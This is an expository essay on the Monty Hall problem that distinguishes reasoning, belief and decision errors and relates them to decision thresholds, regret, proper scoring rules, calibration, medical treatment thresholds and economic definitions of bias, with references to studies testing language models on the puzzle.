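# Does a wrong answer to a Monty Hall problem show a biased decision? Reasoning errors and decision errors in language models

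## The three-door problem and the belief behind the choice

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle named after the host of the American television game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant picks one of three closed doors. One hides a car, and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a door the contestant did not pick, shows a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to the other closed door. Under the usual rules, the contestant should switch, because that door hides the car two times out of three. Most people who hear the puzzle for the first time answer that switching makes no difference, because two doors remain and each seems to have an even chance.

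Psychologists have long used the Monty Hall problem to study errors of judgment in people, and researchers now use it to test large language models. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models this problem and other classic tasks, and listed the biases each task was meant to reveal. For the Monty Hall problem, they listed the gambler's fallacy (the belief that past chance events shift the odds of later, independent ones) and the endowment effect (the tendency to overvalue what one already holds).

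A model can get the probability wrong on such a task and still choose well, so a wrong answer does not show that its decisions are biased. Suppose a model answers that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize, and someone then asks it to pick one. It may stay with the first door or switch to the other. Its probability is equally wrong either way, but if it switches, it has made the best choice available. If it stays, it has chosen badly, but a single bad choice does not show that the model is biased.

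### History

Steve Selvin, of the University of California, Berkeley, posed the puzzle in a letter to *The American Statistician* in February 1975, using three boxes and a set of car keys instead of doors and a car. Several readers wrote back that his answer was wrong. Selvin replied that August in *On the Monty Hall Problem* (1975), explaining that he had assumed Hall knows where the keys are and, if both remaining boxes are empty, opens one of them at random. Hall had also written to Selvin, objecting that contestants cannot exchange their box once the first box opened turns out to be empty.

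The puzzle became famous in September 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's version of it in her column in *Parade*, a magazine that came with many weekend newspapers. She advised switching. By her estimate, she received 10,000 letters, the great majority disagreeing, and close to 1,000 of the critics signed with a PhD, according to Tierney (1991) in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, published in *The New York Times*. One critic, the mathematics professor Robert Sachs, argued that once one door is shown to be a loser, each remaining door has a 1/2 chance of winning, since neither "has any reason to be more likely". Sachs later conceded the point and wrote to her again to apologize.

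### The standard game

The usual solution rests on these rules:

- The car is equally likely to be behind each of the three doors.
- The host knows where it is.
- The host must open a door that the contestant has not picked, and it must reveal a goat.
- If both of the other doors hide goats, the host picks between them at random.
- The host must then offer the switch.

Say that the contestant has picked door 1 and the host has opened door 3. The quantity of interest is the *posterior*, meaning the probability of a state of the world after taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives it in two steps. First multiply the initial probability of each location by the probability that the host would have opened door 3 if the car were there. Then divide each product by the sum of all three, so that the results add up to 1:

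P(car behind door *i* | host opens 3) = P(car behind *i*) × P(host opens 3 | car behind *i*) ÷ P(host opens 3)

| Car behind | Initial probability | Probability that the host opens door 3 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (the contestant's pick) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 (the door on offer) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 (the door now open) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching is better because of the third column, which gives the probability that the host opens door 3 for each position of the car. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open door 2 or door 3, and opens door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, the host must open door 3, because the contestant has chosen door 1 and opening door 2 would reveal the car. The products sum to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives a probability of winning of 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching.

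The even-odds answer goes wrong in that same column. It assumes the host is equally likely to open door 3 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so ruling out door 3 leaves the other two equally likely. Alvarado (2024), in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?*, traces this to a habit of assuming that events are independent until something proves otherwise. The host's move depends on both the contestant's pick and the location of the car. Alvarado also shows how easily a careful count can repeat the mistake. There are nine combinations of car location and first pick, and switching wins in six of them. Someone who lists each door the host could open in a separate row gets twelve rows, six of them wins, and may conclude that the chance is 1/2. But the extra rows come from splitting three of the original nine in two, so those six rows each have a probability of 1/18, while the other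 six each have a probability of 1/9.

### Why the host's procedure matters

The Monty Fall problem, from *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008), changes only how the door opens. The host slips on a banana peel and falls against one of the two unpicked doors, which swings open and happens to show a goat. The contestant sees a goat behind door 3, just as in the standard game, but the posterior is different.

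If the car is behind door 1, a host who opens one of the other two doors at random opens door 3 and shows a goat half the time. If the car is behind door 2, this host again opens door 3 half the time, whereas the standard host always would. If the car is behind door 3, opening it cannot show a goat. The probabilities of seeing a goat behind door 3 are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Multiplying each by the prior of 1/3 gives 1/6, 1/6 and 0, and dividing by their sum of 1/3 gives each closed door a posterior of 1/2, so staying and switching are equally good.

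In 300 games where the contestant picks door 1, the car is behind each door about 100 times. The standard host opens door 3 in about 50 of the games with the car behind door 1 and in all 100 with the car behind door 2. The random host opens door 3 in about 50 games of each kind. In the other 50 games with the car behind door 2, the random host opens door 2 and exposes the car, so the count excludes the games that make switching worthwhile under the standard rules.

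The probability even depends on how the host chooses between two goats. Suppose a host with a free choice opens the higher-numbered door with probability *p*. Rosenthal shows that when the host opens door 3, switching wins with probability 1/(1 + *p*). This is 2/3 when *p* is 1/2, and it falls from 1 to 1/2 as *p* rises from 0 to 1. A contestant who is mistaken about *p* will get the probability wrong, but switching is never worse than staying.

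Switching can be the wrong choice if the host doesn't have to offer it. Martin Gardner, who had published an equivalent puzzle in 1959, told Tierney that a malevolent host could open a second door only when the first pick was right, so that switching never wins. Hall showed this at his own dining table, winning eight rounds in a row against a contestant who followed vos Savant's advice to switch.

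The column in *Parade* did not rule out such a host. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis find four gaps in its wording: how likely the prize is to be behind each door at the start, whether the host had to reveal a goat, how the host chooses between two goats, and whether the host had to offer the switch. They do not think the gaps matter much, since readers of a puzzle can usually tell which assumptions to make, and vos Savant said that her critics never raised the objection. That is a fair defense of the puzzle, but the gaps still make a model's answer harder to score, because 1/2 is the correct posterior for the random host. Unless the question states the rules, an answer of 1/2 may come from a faulty calculation or from a correct calculation for a different game.

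### Errors of reasoning, belief and decision

A *reasoning error* is an invalid step of inference, whether or not the final answer is right. Fallis and Lewis describe a reasoner who lists the possible locations, crosses out the one that the evidence excludes, and rescales the probabilities of the rest, without asking how likely the evidence was under each. This method gives 1/2, which is wrong in the standard game but happens to be right with the random host.

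Language models make errors of this kind too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps which steps in a model's written reasoning serve as premises for others, found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer and another 6.0% contributed to a correct one. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's experiments, Google's early chatbot Bard reached the right answer through faulty reasoning in 23.3% of its responses, and in 13.3% it reasoned correctly but gave a wrong answer.

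A *belief error* is a gap between the probability an agent states or acts on and the correct posterior. An agent that gives door 2 a probability of 1/2 in the standard game underestimates it by 1/6.

Whether a choice is wrong also depends on what the agent stands to gain. The *expected payoff* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For a contestant who wants the car and has no use for a goat, switching has an expected payoff of two thirds of a car, and staying has one of one third. An agent makes a *decision error* when it chooses an option whose expected payoff, under the correct posterior, is lower than that of another available option. The size of the error is its *regret*, the expected payoff of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. Staying has a regret of one third of a car, and switching has none.

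Regret in this sense does not depend on how the game turns out or how the player feels about losing. Tierney played ten rounds against Hall, switched every time, and won eight cars and two goats. The two goats were bad luck, and his decisions in those rounds were as good as in the other eight.

Belief and choice can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations in the standard game:

| | Right choice: switches to door 2 | Wrong choice: stays with door 1 |
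|---|---|---|
| **Right belief: door 2 has a chance of 2/3** | The model gives door 2 a chance of 2/3 and takes it. No error of belief or decision. | The model gives door 2 a chance of 2/3 and keeps door 1 all the same. Decision error only. |
| **Wrong belief: door 2 has a chance of 1/2** | The model rates the doors as equal and happens to take door 2. Belief error only. | The model rates the doors as equal and keeps door 1. Belief error and decision error. |

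An answer of "equally likely" places a model in the bottom row but does not determine the column. Either choice is consistent with believing the two doors are equally likely, so something else has to break the tie. In people, it is often a reluctance to give up the first door. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015), in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, a review of the psychological experiments, treat the illusion of equal odds and the preference for staying as separate causes, each able to operate without the other. The top right cell is stranger because the choice there goes against the agent's own stated probability.

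Some wrong answers do not fit in the table. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi print a reply from Llama 2 7b, a small model released by Meta in 2023. In this version of the problem, the host has opened door 2. The model answers that the candidate will lose by keeping door 1 and win by switching to door 3, and that it therefore does not matter which the candidate does. The reasoning error is obvious, but the reply contains no probability from which to measure a belief error, and the model picks no door, so there is no decision to call wrong.

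### What one wrong answer leaves open

A *biased decision* is a decision error that recurs in the same direction across cases, so one answer is not enough to show it. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defined bias as the average error in judgments, as distinct from noise, the unwanted variation among them. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams of marksmen. One team's shots are consistently off target in the same way, perhaps because the gunsight is bent, while another's scatter widely around the bull's-eye. A single shot to the left of the bull's-eye could have come from either team.

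Language models' answers to the same question can vary a good deal from run to run. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave every task to every model ten times and often got both right and wrong answers from the same model. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) put data-science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times each, and on some of the harder kinds of question, correct and failed answers came up about equally often. A steady overall score can hide this variation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined a language model used to grade other models' answers, and found that an unchanged rerun moved the total by about a point but altered 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

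A single run is weak evidence of how a model chooses. A model that always stays is twice as likely to answer "stay" as one that stays or switches with equal probability, so by Bayes' rule one "stay" favors the first model by only two to one. Five runs that all end in "stay" favor it by 32 to one.

More runs of the standard game will not show whether a model's errors lean in one direction, because staying is the only decision error the game permits. A model that errs at random in three games out of ten would have the same record as a model with a mild bias toward its first door, since every error would be a "stay". Separating them takes games in which staying is correct, where the biased model would do well and the other would still make mistakes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) included a disguised game of this kind. Recent models are nearly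 perfect on the classic puzzles, but several of them answered "switch" here too, apparently repeating the familiar solution. People usually make the opposite error.

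## When a wrong probability leads to a worse choice

If the contestant has to pay a fee to switch, staying can become the better choice, even though the fee doesn't change the probability that the car is behind the first door. The size of the fee also determines whether an error of belief is harmful. A contestant who underestimates the probability that the car is behind the other door will wrongly refuse to switch at some fees, but at others will make the same choice as a contestant who has the correct probability.

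### The threshold for switching

Let *p* be the true probability that the other closed door hides the car, and *q* the probability the contestant gives it. The car is worth *V*, a goat is worth nothing, and switching costs a fee *c*, win or lose. Only two doors are still closed, so the first door wins with probability 1 − *p*. The expected payoffs are:

- switching: *pV* − *c*
- staying: (1 − *p*)*V*

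Switching is better by (2*p* − 1)*V* − *c*. This is positive when *p* is above

*t* = (1 + *c*/*V*)/2

which is the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the best choice changes from one option to the other. Without a fee it is 1/2. Every tenth of the car's value added to the fee raises it by 0.05, and it reaches 1 when the fee equals the value of the car. If the host pays the contestant to switch, *c* is negative and the threshold falls below 1/2.

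Written in terms of *t*, the advantage of switching is 2*V*(*p* − *t*). A contestant who wants the highest expected payoff can only go by *q*, and so switches when *q* is above *t*. This choice differs from the best one only if *t* lies between *p* and *q*. The regret is then the difference between the two expected payoffs:

regret = 2*V*|*p* − *t*| if *t* lies between *p* and *q*, and 0 if it does not

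The belief *q* determines whether a contestant loses anything, but not how much. In the standard game, *p* is 2/3, and with a fee of 0.1*V* for switching, a contestant should switch only if *q* is above 0.55. A contestant with *q* = 0.54 stays and loses 0.233*V*. One with *q* = 0.01 loses the same amount, though the error in belief is about five times as large. One with *q* = 0.56 switches and loses nothing.

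The formula holds for any choice between two options whose payoffs depend on one uncertain event. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) proves it with the stakes scaled to 1, so that the regret is the distance from the true probability to the threshold. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) uses the formula to audit language models that predict the outcomes of actions. In the audit, a model carries out an action if its predicted probability of a hazard is at or below a fixed threshold, and it incurs regret only when the true probability would have led to the opposite choice. The average error in a model's probabilities therefore does not determine its regret.

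### The tie at even odds

With no fee, the threshold is 1/2, which is exactly what a contestant believes who thinks the two doors are equally likely. That belief does not settle the choice, so the regret in the standard game depends on how the contestant breaks the tie:

- always switching: 0
- always staying: *V*/3
- tossing a fair coin: *V*/6 on average

A contestant who believes each door has a 1/2 chance has no reason to prefer staying or switching, so a small payment should decide the choice. If switching costs a dollar, the contestant should stay, and loses almost *V*/3 on average. If the host instead adds a dollar for switching, the contestant should switch, and loses nothing. Anyone who turns down the dollar either gives the other door a chance below 1/2 or has a reason for staying unrelated to where the car is. Raising the bonus until the contestant switches measures the combined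 effect of the two.

### Three games with fees

**The standard game.** The table shows what happens to a contestant who believes 1/2 when the correct probability is 2/3.

| Fee | Threshold | Payoff of switching | Payoff of staying | Contestant's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.667*V* | 0.333*V* | Either | 0 or 0.333*V* |
| 0.1*V* | 0.55 | 0.567*V* | 0.333*V* | Stay | 0.233*V* |
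| 0.4*V* | 0.70 | 0.267*V* | 0.333*V* | Stay | 0 |

Switching is worth paying for only up to a fee of *V*/3. At a fee of 0.4*V*, a contestant who thinks the odds are even correctly stays, despite having the wrong probability. Paying that fee makes sense only if switching wins with a probability above 0.7, and both 1/2 and the correct 2/3 are below that. A contestant who knows the famous solution and switches regardless of the fee would lose an average of 0.067*V* compared with staying.

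If the host opens a door at random and happens to show a goat, *p* is 1/2. Suppose a contestant, or a language model repeating the textbook solution, answers "switch, 2/3". Without a fee, this wrong probability does no harm, because both doors are equally good. With a fee *c* between 0 and *V*/3, the threshold for switching lies between 1/2 and 2/3, so the contestant pays to switch and does worse by *c*, on average, than by staying. If the fee is above *V*/3, the contestant stays and loses nothing.

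A free game can therefore show the harm in this answer only if the first door is the better one. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes such a game, a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem in which the correct answer is "Not Switch" and switching loses *V*/3.

Now suppose all three doors stay closed and the host offers to exchange door 1 for door 2. Each door wins with probability 1/3, so the first door's probability is no longer 1 − *p*, and the threshold formula needs a second probability, *s*, for the first door. Switching is then better by (*p* − *s*)*V* − *c*. Because *p* and *s* are equal here, this comes to −*c*, so switching makes no difference when it is free and is a mistake at any fee. A contestant who carries over the standard answer, 2/3 for switching and 1/3 for staying, will pay any fee below *V*/3 without improving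 the chance of winning.

A contestant who gives doors 1 and 2 a chance of 1/2 each is also wrong, overestimating both by 1/6. But the choice depends only on the difference between the two chances, and the equal errors cancel, so this contestant chooses correctly at every fee. The mistake would matter in a bet on door 3, which this contestant gives no chance.

### Recovering a belief from a series of prices

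One choice shows only which side of the threshold a belief is on. A series of choices at different fees can locate it. At the highest fee the contestant is willing to pay, call it *c*\*, switching and staying seem equally good, so the belief equals the threshold:

*q* = (1 + *c*\*/*V*)/2

A contestant who will pay up to *V*/3 to switch believes that switching wins with probability 2/3, and one who will pay up to 0.2*V* believes the probability is 0.6. In practice the fees come in steps, so the choices only narrow the belief to a range. A contestant who switches at a fee of 0.30*V* but stays at 0.35*V* has a belief between 0.65 and 0.675. To measure beliefs below 1/2, the list of fees must also include bonuses for switching.

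The experimenter should give the contestant a reason to answer truthfully. One way is to ask for a choice at every fee on the list, then draw one fee at random and carry out the choice made for it. A contestant who claims to accept fees higher than the switch seems worth may have to pay one of them, and one who claims to refuse acceptable fees may miss a good deal. If a contestant refuses at 0.2*V* and accepts at 0.3*V*, no single belief explains both choices. Repeating the list will show whether that was a slip. Experimenters can also state the threshold directly or express it as betting odds. Smolin and Wilder (2026) do both with language models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treating a threshold of 33% as equivalent to a bet at 2:1.

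With money, the highest fee also depends on the contestant's attitude to risk, because the fee is certain and winning the car is not. Suppose a contestant correctly believes that switching wins with probability 2/3, owns 0.35*V* in total, and values wealth by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. This contestant would pay at most about 0.276*V*. The formula then gives a belief of 0.64, so an observer would infer a belief error that doesn't exist. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) points out that theoretical work on recovering people's probabilities from their choices stresses the need for strong auxiliary assumptions.

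Risk attitude doesn't affect the choice if the contestant gives up chances of winning, instead of money, to switch. Suppose a draw has 100 tickets and one prize, and the contestant starts with 50 tickets. Finding the car adds another 50, and switching loses 10. Each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of the prize, so *V* is 50, *c* is 10 and the threshold is 0.6. A contestant who believes that switching has a 2/3 chance of finding the car expects a 73.3% chance of the prize from switching and 66.7% from staying. One who believes the chance is 1/2 expects 65% from switching and 75% from staying.

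The only final outcomes are the prize or nothing, so anyone who wants the prize, cautious or bold, will prefer the larger chance of it. The method still assumes that the contestant combines the chances of the two stages correctly. It also doesn't remove a fondness for the first door, which would lower the highest fee and look like a lower belief.

### Scoring rules as averages of decision losses

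Evaluators more often ask for a probability and score it against what happened. A *scoring rule* sets a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome, and it is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Both are proper, but scoring by the absolute difference is not, because a forecaster who believes 2/3 would minimize their expected penalty by stating 1.

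Two results explain what such scores measure. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that every proper score comes from a convex (bowl-shaped) function φ. If the truth is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected penalty is higher than it would be for stating *p* by

φ(*p*) − φ(*q*) − φ′(*q*)(*p* − *q*)

which is the gap at *p* between the curve and the line that touches it at *q*. For the Brier score, φ(*x*) is *x*², and the gap is (*p* − *q*)².

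Mark Schervish connected the scores to decisions in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), generalizing a 1966 result by Shuford and colleagues. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from many two-option decisions, one for each threshold between 0 and 1. The weights depend on Savage's function φ, with more weight on thresholds where φ curves more sharply.

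In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) explains why someone might want such a sum. His example is a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. With the payoffs he assumes, she should take it if the chance of rain is above 0.4, so for this decision a forecast of 0.1 is as good as one of 0.3. But she may also use the forecast for other decisions with other thresholds, and she does not yet know which. Her expected loss from a wrong probability is the average of the losses at those thresholds, weighted by how likely she is to face each one and how much is at stake.

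The same average for the three-door game starts from thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, which means fees spread evenly from a bonus of *V* to a charge of *V*. With *p* at 2/3 and *q* at 1/2, the threshold falls between them one time in six. In those cases the regret ranges from *V*/3, when the threshold is next to 1/2, down to 0, when it is next to 2/3, and averages *V*/6. The mean over all thresholds is one sixth of that, or *V*/36. For any *p* and *q*, adding up the regret between them gives

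mean regret = ∫ 2*V*|*p* − *t*| d*t* = *V*(*p* − *q*)²

which is *V* times the expected excess in the Brier score.

When switching is free, however, a contestant who believes the probability is 1/2 is indifferent between the doors, and staying can cost them an expected *V*/3, 12 times the mean loss. If the car is worth $30,000, they lose $10,000 by staying, compared with a mean loss of about $830.

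Other scores weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score gives threshold *t* a weight proportional to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 0 or 1. Levinstein thinks this roughly suits a homeowner's belief about fire, because the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 affects how much insurance is worth buying. It is less suitable for extremely small probabilities, since hardly any decision depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million. For beliefs about rain, he prefers the spherical score, which puts more weight on thresholds near 1/2.

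The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but the Korean agency's logarithmic score was infinite because it had given zero probability to at least one outcome that then occurred. They recommend plotting the average loss at every threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower than another's throughout, its forecasts are better for any decision. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the user's threshold.

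An evaluator who knows roughly which decisions matter can choose the weights to suit them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that state their chances of completing a task. One of its scores gives the most weight to thresholds around 1/4, so it heavily penalizes agents that report a good chance of success and then fail. Such overconfidence can delay handing the task to a person.

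### What calibration scores leave out

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, the average absolute difference between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. A model that answers 1/2 in every standard game has an expected calibration error of 1/6. This error is the same at every fee, but the model's regret is 0.233*V* at a fee of 0.1*V* and zero at a fee of 0.4*V*.

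A perfect calibration score does not rule out decision errors either. Suppose half the games have a standard host and half have a random host who has shown a goat. The other door wins in 2/3 of the games with a standard host and 1/2 of those with a random host, or 7/12 overall. A model that cannot tell the hosts apart and always answers 7/12 is perfectly calibrated. If switching carries a fee of 0.1*V*, the threshold for switching is 0.55, so the model always switches. In games with a random host, it loses 0.1*V* on average compared with staying.

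Several recent papers on calibration measure how much miscalibrated predictions harm decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) criticizes the expected calibration error because tiny changes in the predictions can make it jump. It looks for a measure that puts an upper bound on the harm to any decision maker and can be estimated from a small sample. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes two measures of this harm. One is the payoff a decision maker loses by trusting a miscalibrated predictor in a given task, and the other is the largest such loss over all tasks whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

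In the three-door game, regret is largest when the threshold is right next to the contestant's own belief, where it comes close to 2*V*|*p* − *q*|. This worst-case regret grows in proportion to the belief error, whereas the average regret over evenly spread thresholds grows with the square of the error. For a contestant who believes 1/2, the worst case is the free game, so the usual mistake in the classic puzzle leads to the largest possible regret if the contestant stays.

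Even these measures would give a perfect score to the model that always answers 7/12. As *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains, they compare a decision maker who takes the predictions at face value with one who may reinterpret them, for example by reading every "7/12" as some other number. No reinterpretation would help here because the model gives the same answer for both hosts, and it could do better only by telling the hosts apart. The thresholds and the information missing from the predictions determine whether a calibration error leads to bad decisions and whether good calibration prevents them.

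### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same kind of choice when they have to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer brought the threshold into medicine in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the rule. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *H* the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above

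1/(1 + *B*/*H*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. The same rule applies to the door game, with switching as the treatment. Switching gains *V* − *c* if the other door has the car and loses *V* + *c* if it does not. Substituting these for *B* and *H* gives a threshold of (1 + *c*/*V*)/2 again.

In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) worked out how likely malaria must be to justify treating a patient with fever in rural Burkina Faso. They assumed that the drugs kill at most one patient in 10,000, and that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of children under five who have it and 0.14% of older patients. Counting only deaths, the threshold is a 0.3% probability of malaria for young children and 7.1% for everyone else.

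In the rainy season, malaria causes about 63% of fevers in young children. A nurse who estimated 20% would be off by 43 percentage points but would still treat every child correctly. In the dry season, malaria causes 1.7% of fevers in older patients. A nurse who estimated 10% would be off by only about eight points but would treat patients who are better off untreated. On these assumptions, this would cause about eight extra deaths per 100,000 patients.

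A change in the payoffs can also reverse the decision while the probability stays the same. For older patients in the rainy season, malaria accounts for 25.1% of fevers, above the treatment threshold of 7.1%. When Bisoffi and colleagues include the price of the standard drugs and value a life saved at €3,150, the threshold rises to 52.5%, and treatment is no longer the better choice.

Often the doctor can also order a test. For this case, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and otherwise test and act on the result. If we again count only deaths, the thresholds for older patients in the rainy season are 3% and 60.9%. The probability for these patients is 25.1%,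 so the nurse should test. A nurse who believed it was 10% or 50% would also test.

For young children in the dry season, the probability is 3.2% and the upper threshold is 3.1%. Underestimating the probability by 0.2 percentage points would change the choice from treating to testing, but this would do almost no harm because the two actions are nearly equally good so close to the threshold.

Doctors have not used the rule widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation they offer is that people weigh harms and benefits differently. In their version of the formula, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. So a doctor who withholds treatment when the probability of disease is above the standard threshold may be underestimating that probability, or may have judged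 it correctly and given more weight to the harms.

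## What economists count as a bias

Economists judge bias by at least four criteria, so two economists can agree on what a contestant believed, chose and lost, and still disagree about whether the contestant was biased. Under the *probability criterion*, any departure from correct reasoning about probabilities is a bias. Under the *choice criterion*, only the agent's actions count. Under the *cost criterion*, a departure matters only in proportion to what the agent loses by it. Under the *environment criterion*, a way of judging or choosing is sound if it works well in the situations where the agent uses it, even if it breaks a rule of probability.

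### Departures from correct probability

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of research going back to the 1960s, defines a bias as "any deviation from correct reasoning about probabilities or Bayesian updating." This definition covers a contestant's belief that the other door has a 1/2 chance of hiding the prize, whether the contestant then switches or stays. It also covers errors with different causes. People may expect tails after a run of heads because they have a mistaken picture of how coins behave, or trust an average of ten observations as much as an average of a thousand because they have missed a principle of statistics. Benjamin notes that the cause can affect who makes an error and whether training would reduce it.

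The economist Matthew Rabin calls agents *quasi-Bayesian* if they apply Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong model of the world. For example, a contestant who hears the standard rules but pictures a host opening doors at random will calculate 1/2, which is correct for that host. Benjamin counts models of quasi-Bayesian agents among the models of biased belief.

The main reason to judge beliefs directly is that people carry them from one decision to the next. They rely on probabilities when they buy insurance, save for retirement or look for a job, so an error that is harmless in one decision may be harmful in another. An economist who knows the belief can predict both decisions if people's errors follow a pattern, and Benjamin finds that they do. In experiments with a known correct answer, people mostly revise their probabilities too little, but they may revise them too much when the evidence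 is weak, agrees with what they already thought, or contradicts a very high or very low initial probability.

Economists often have no record of what people believed. A contestant who switched doors for free may have thought the other door's chance of winning was 1/2, 2/3 or 0.9. Benjamin suspects that this lack of data is why research on biased beliefs has had little influence on applied economics outside finance. Economists can now more easily collect their own data and ask people for their probabilities, but a survey answer may have no connection to what the person does. Under the probability criterion, a wrong answer is a bias even if the person never acts on it.

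### Choices and as-if rationality

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions are. This gave them a reason to disregard what people say about their own reasoning. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book that shares the essay's title, describes the essay as the most cited, influential and controversial writing on method in twentieth-century economics.

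One of Friedman's examples, which he had used earlier with Leonard Savage, is an expert billiard player. The player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the best paths of the balls, although he may only be able to say that he "just figures it out". Friedman thought that businesses likewise behave as if they had calculated how to earn the highest expected return. A businessman may say that he simply sets prices to cover his average cost, but Friedman did not consider this remark a test of the theory. Businesses that stray far from the best policy lose money and eventually close, however they set their prices.

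Savage gave the idea a mathematical form in 1954. He showed that a person whose choices among bets satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if they gave each event a probability and each outcome a value, then picked the option with the highest expected value. These probabilities summarize the person's choices, and the person need not be able to state them.

This approach fits a contestant who says the probability is 1/2 but switches anyway, because over many games that contestant wins as often as one who can derive the correct answer. It treats the stated probability of 1/2 the same way it treats the businessman's remark about average cost.

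But the same contestant may do worse if switching carries a small fee, because someone who acts on a belief of 1/2 will refuse to pay it. Friedman discussed a similar limit in physics. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather, so he concluded that a hypothesis must include the circumstances in which it works. For this contestant, the hypothesis of as-if rationality works when switching is free and fails when there is a small fee.

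Savage's axioms also require only consistency. A contestant who acts on a belief of 1/2 at every fee is consistent, but still turns down switches that are worth the fee. An economist can call these refusals errors only by judging them against the correct posterior. Friedman's argument about survival doesn't apply either, because it depends on a business losing money year after year by pricing badly, and a game show contestant plays only once.

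### Near-rational behavior and flat payoffs

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen introduced the idea of *near-rational* behavior in 1985. An agent is near-rational if its choice is only slightly worse than the best possible one. People have little reason to correct such errors, because the gain would be very small and correcting them takes attention and effort.

Many such errors are possible because payoffs tend to be flat near the best choice. Suppose a seller has no costs and sells 100 − *x* units at a price of *x* dollars. Profit is highest at $50, when the seller sells 50 units and earns $2,500. At $55, the seller sells 45 units and earns $2,475, so a price 10% too high lowers profit by only 1%. The loss is (*x* − 50)² dollars, so an error half as large causes a quarter of the loss.

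Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, applied this reasoning to laboratory auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. The results appeared to contradict simple equilibrium models of bidding. Harrison argued that researchers should measure how much bidders lose in expected earnings, instead of how far their bids are from the predicted ones. He concluded that the evidence was too weak by that measure to reject the models.

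The size of a bidding error depends on whether it is measured by the bid or by the money lost. Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each has a private value for the item, and every value between $0 and $10 is equally likely. One bidder always bids half of their value. If the other values the item at $8, the best bid is $4, which wins 80% of the time and gains $4 per win, or $3.20 on average. A bid of $4.40 wins 88% of the time and gains $3.60 per win, or about $3.17 on average. Bidding 10% too high therefore lowers the average gain by about three cents, or 1%.

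Cox, Smith and Walker, whose research Harrison had criticized, replied in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions: Comment*. They rejected his premise that payoffs are a "more natural" test of bidding behavior than bids, and objected that he had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence. There is also a problem with the direction of the errors. A bidder with little reason to be exact could bid too high or too low, so if nearly everyone bids too high, flat payoffs may explain why the error lasts but not why people make it in the first place.

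An error that costs the agent almost nothing can also cost others a lot. When the seller charges $55 instead of $50, sales fall by 10%. The buyers' total gain (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) falls from $1,250 to $1,012.50. This loss of $237.50 is more than nine times the seller's.

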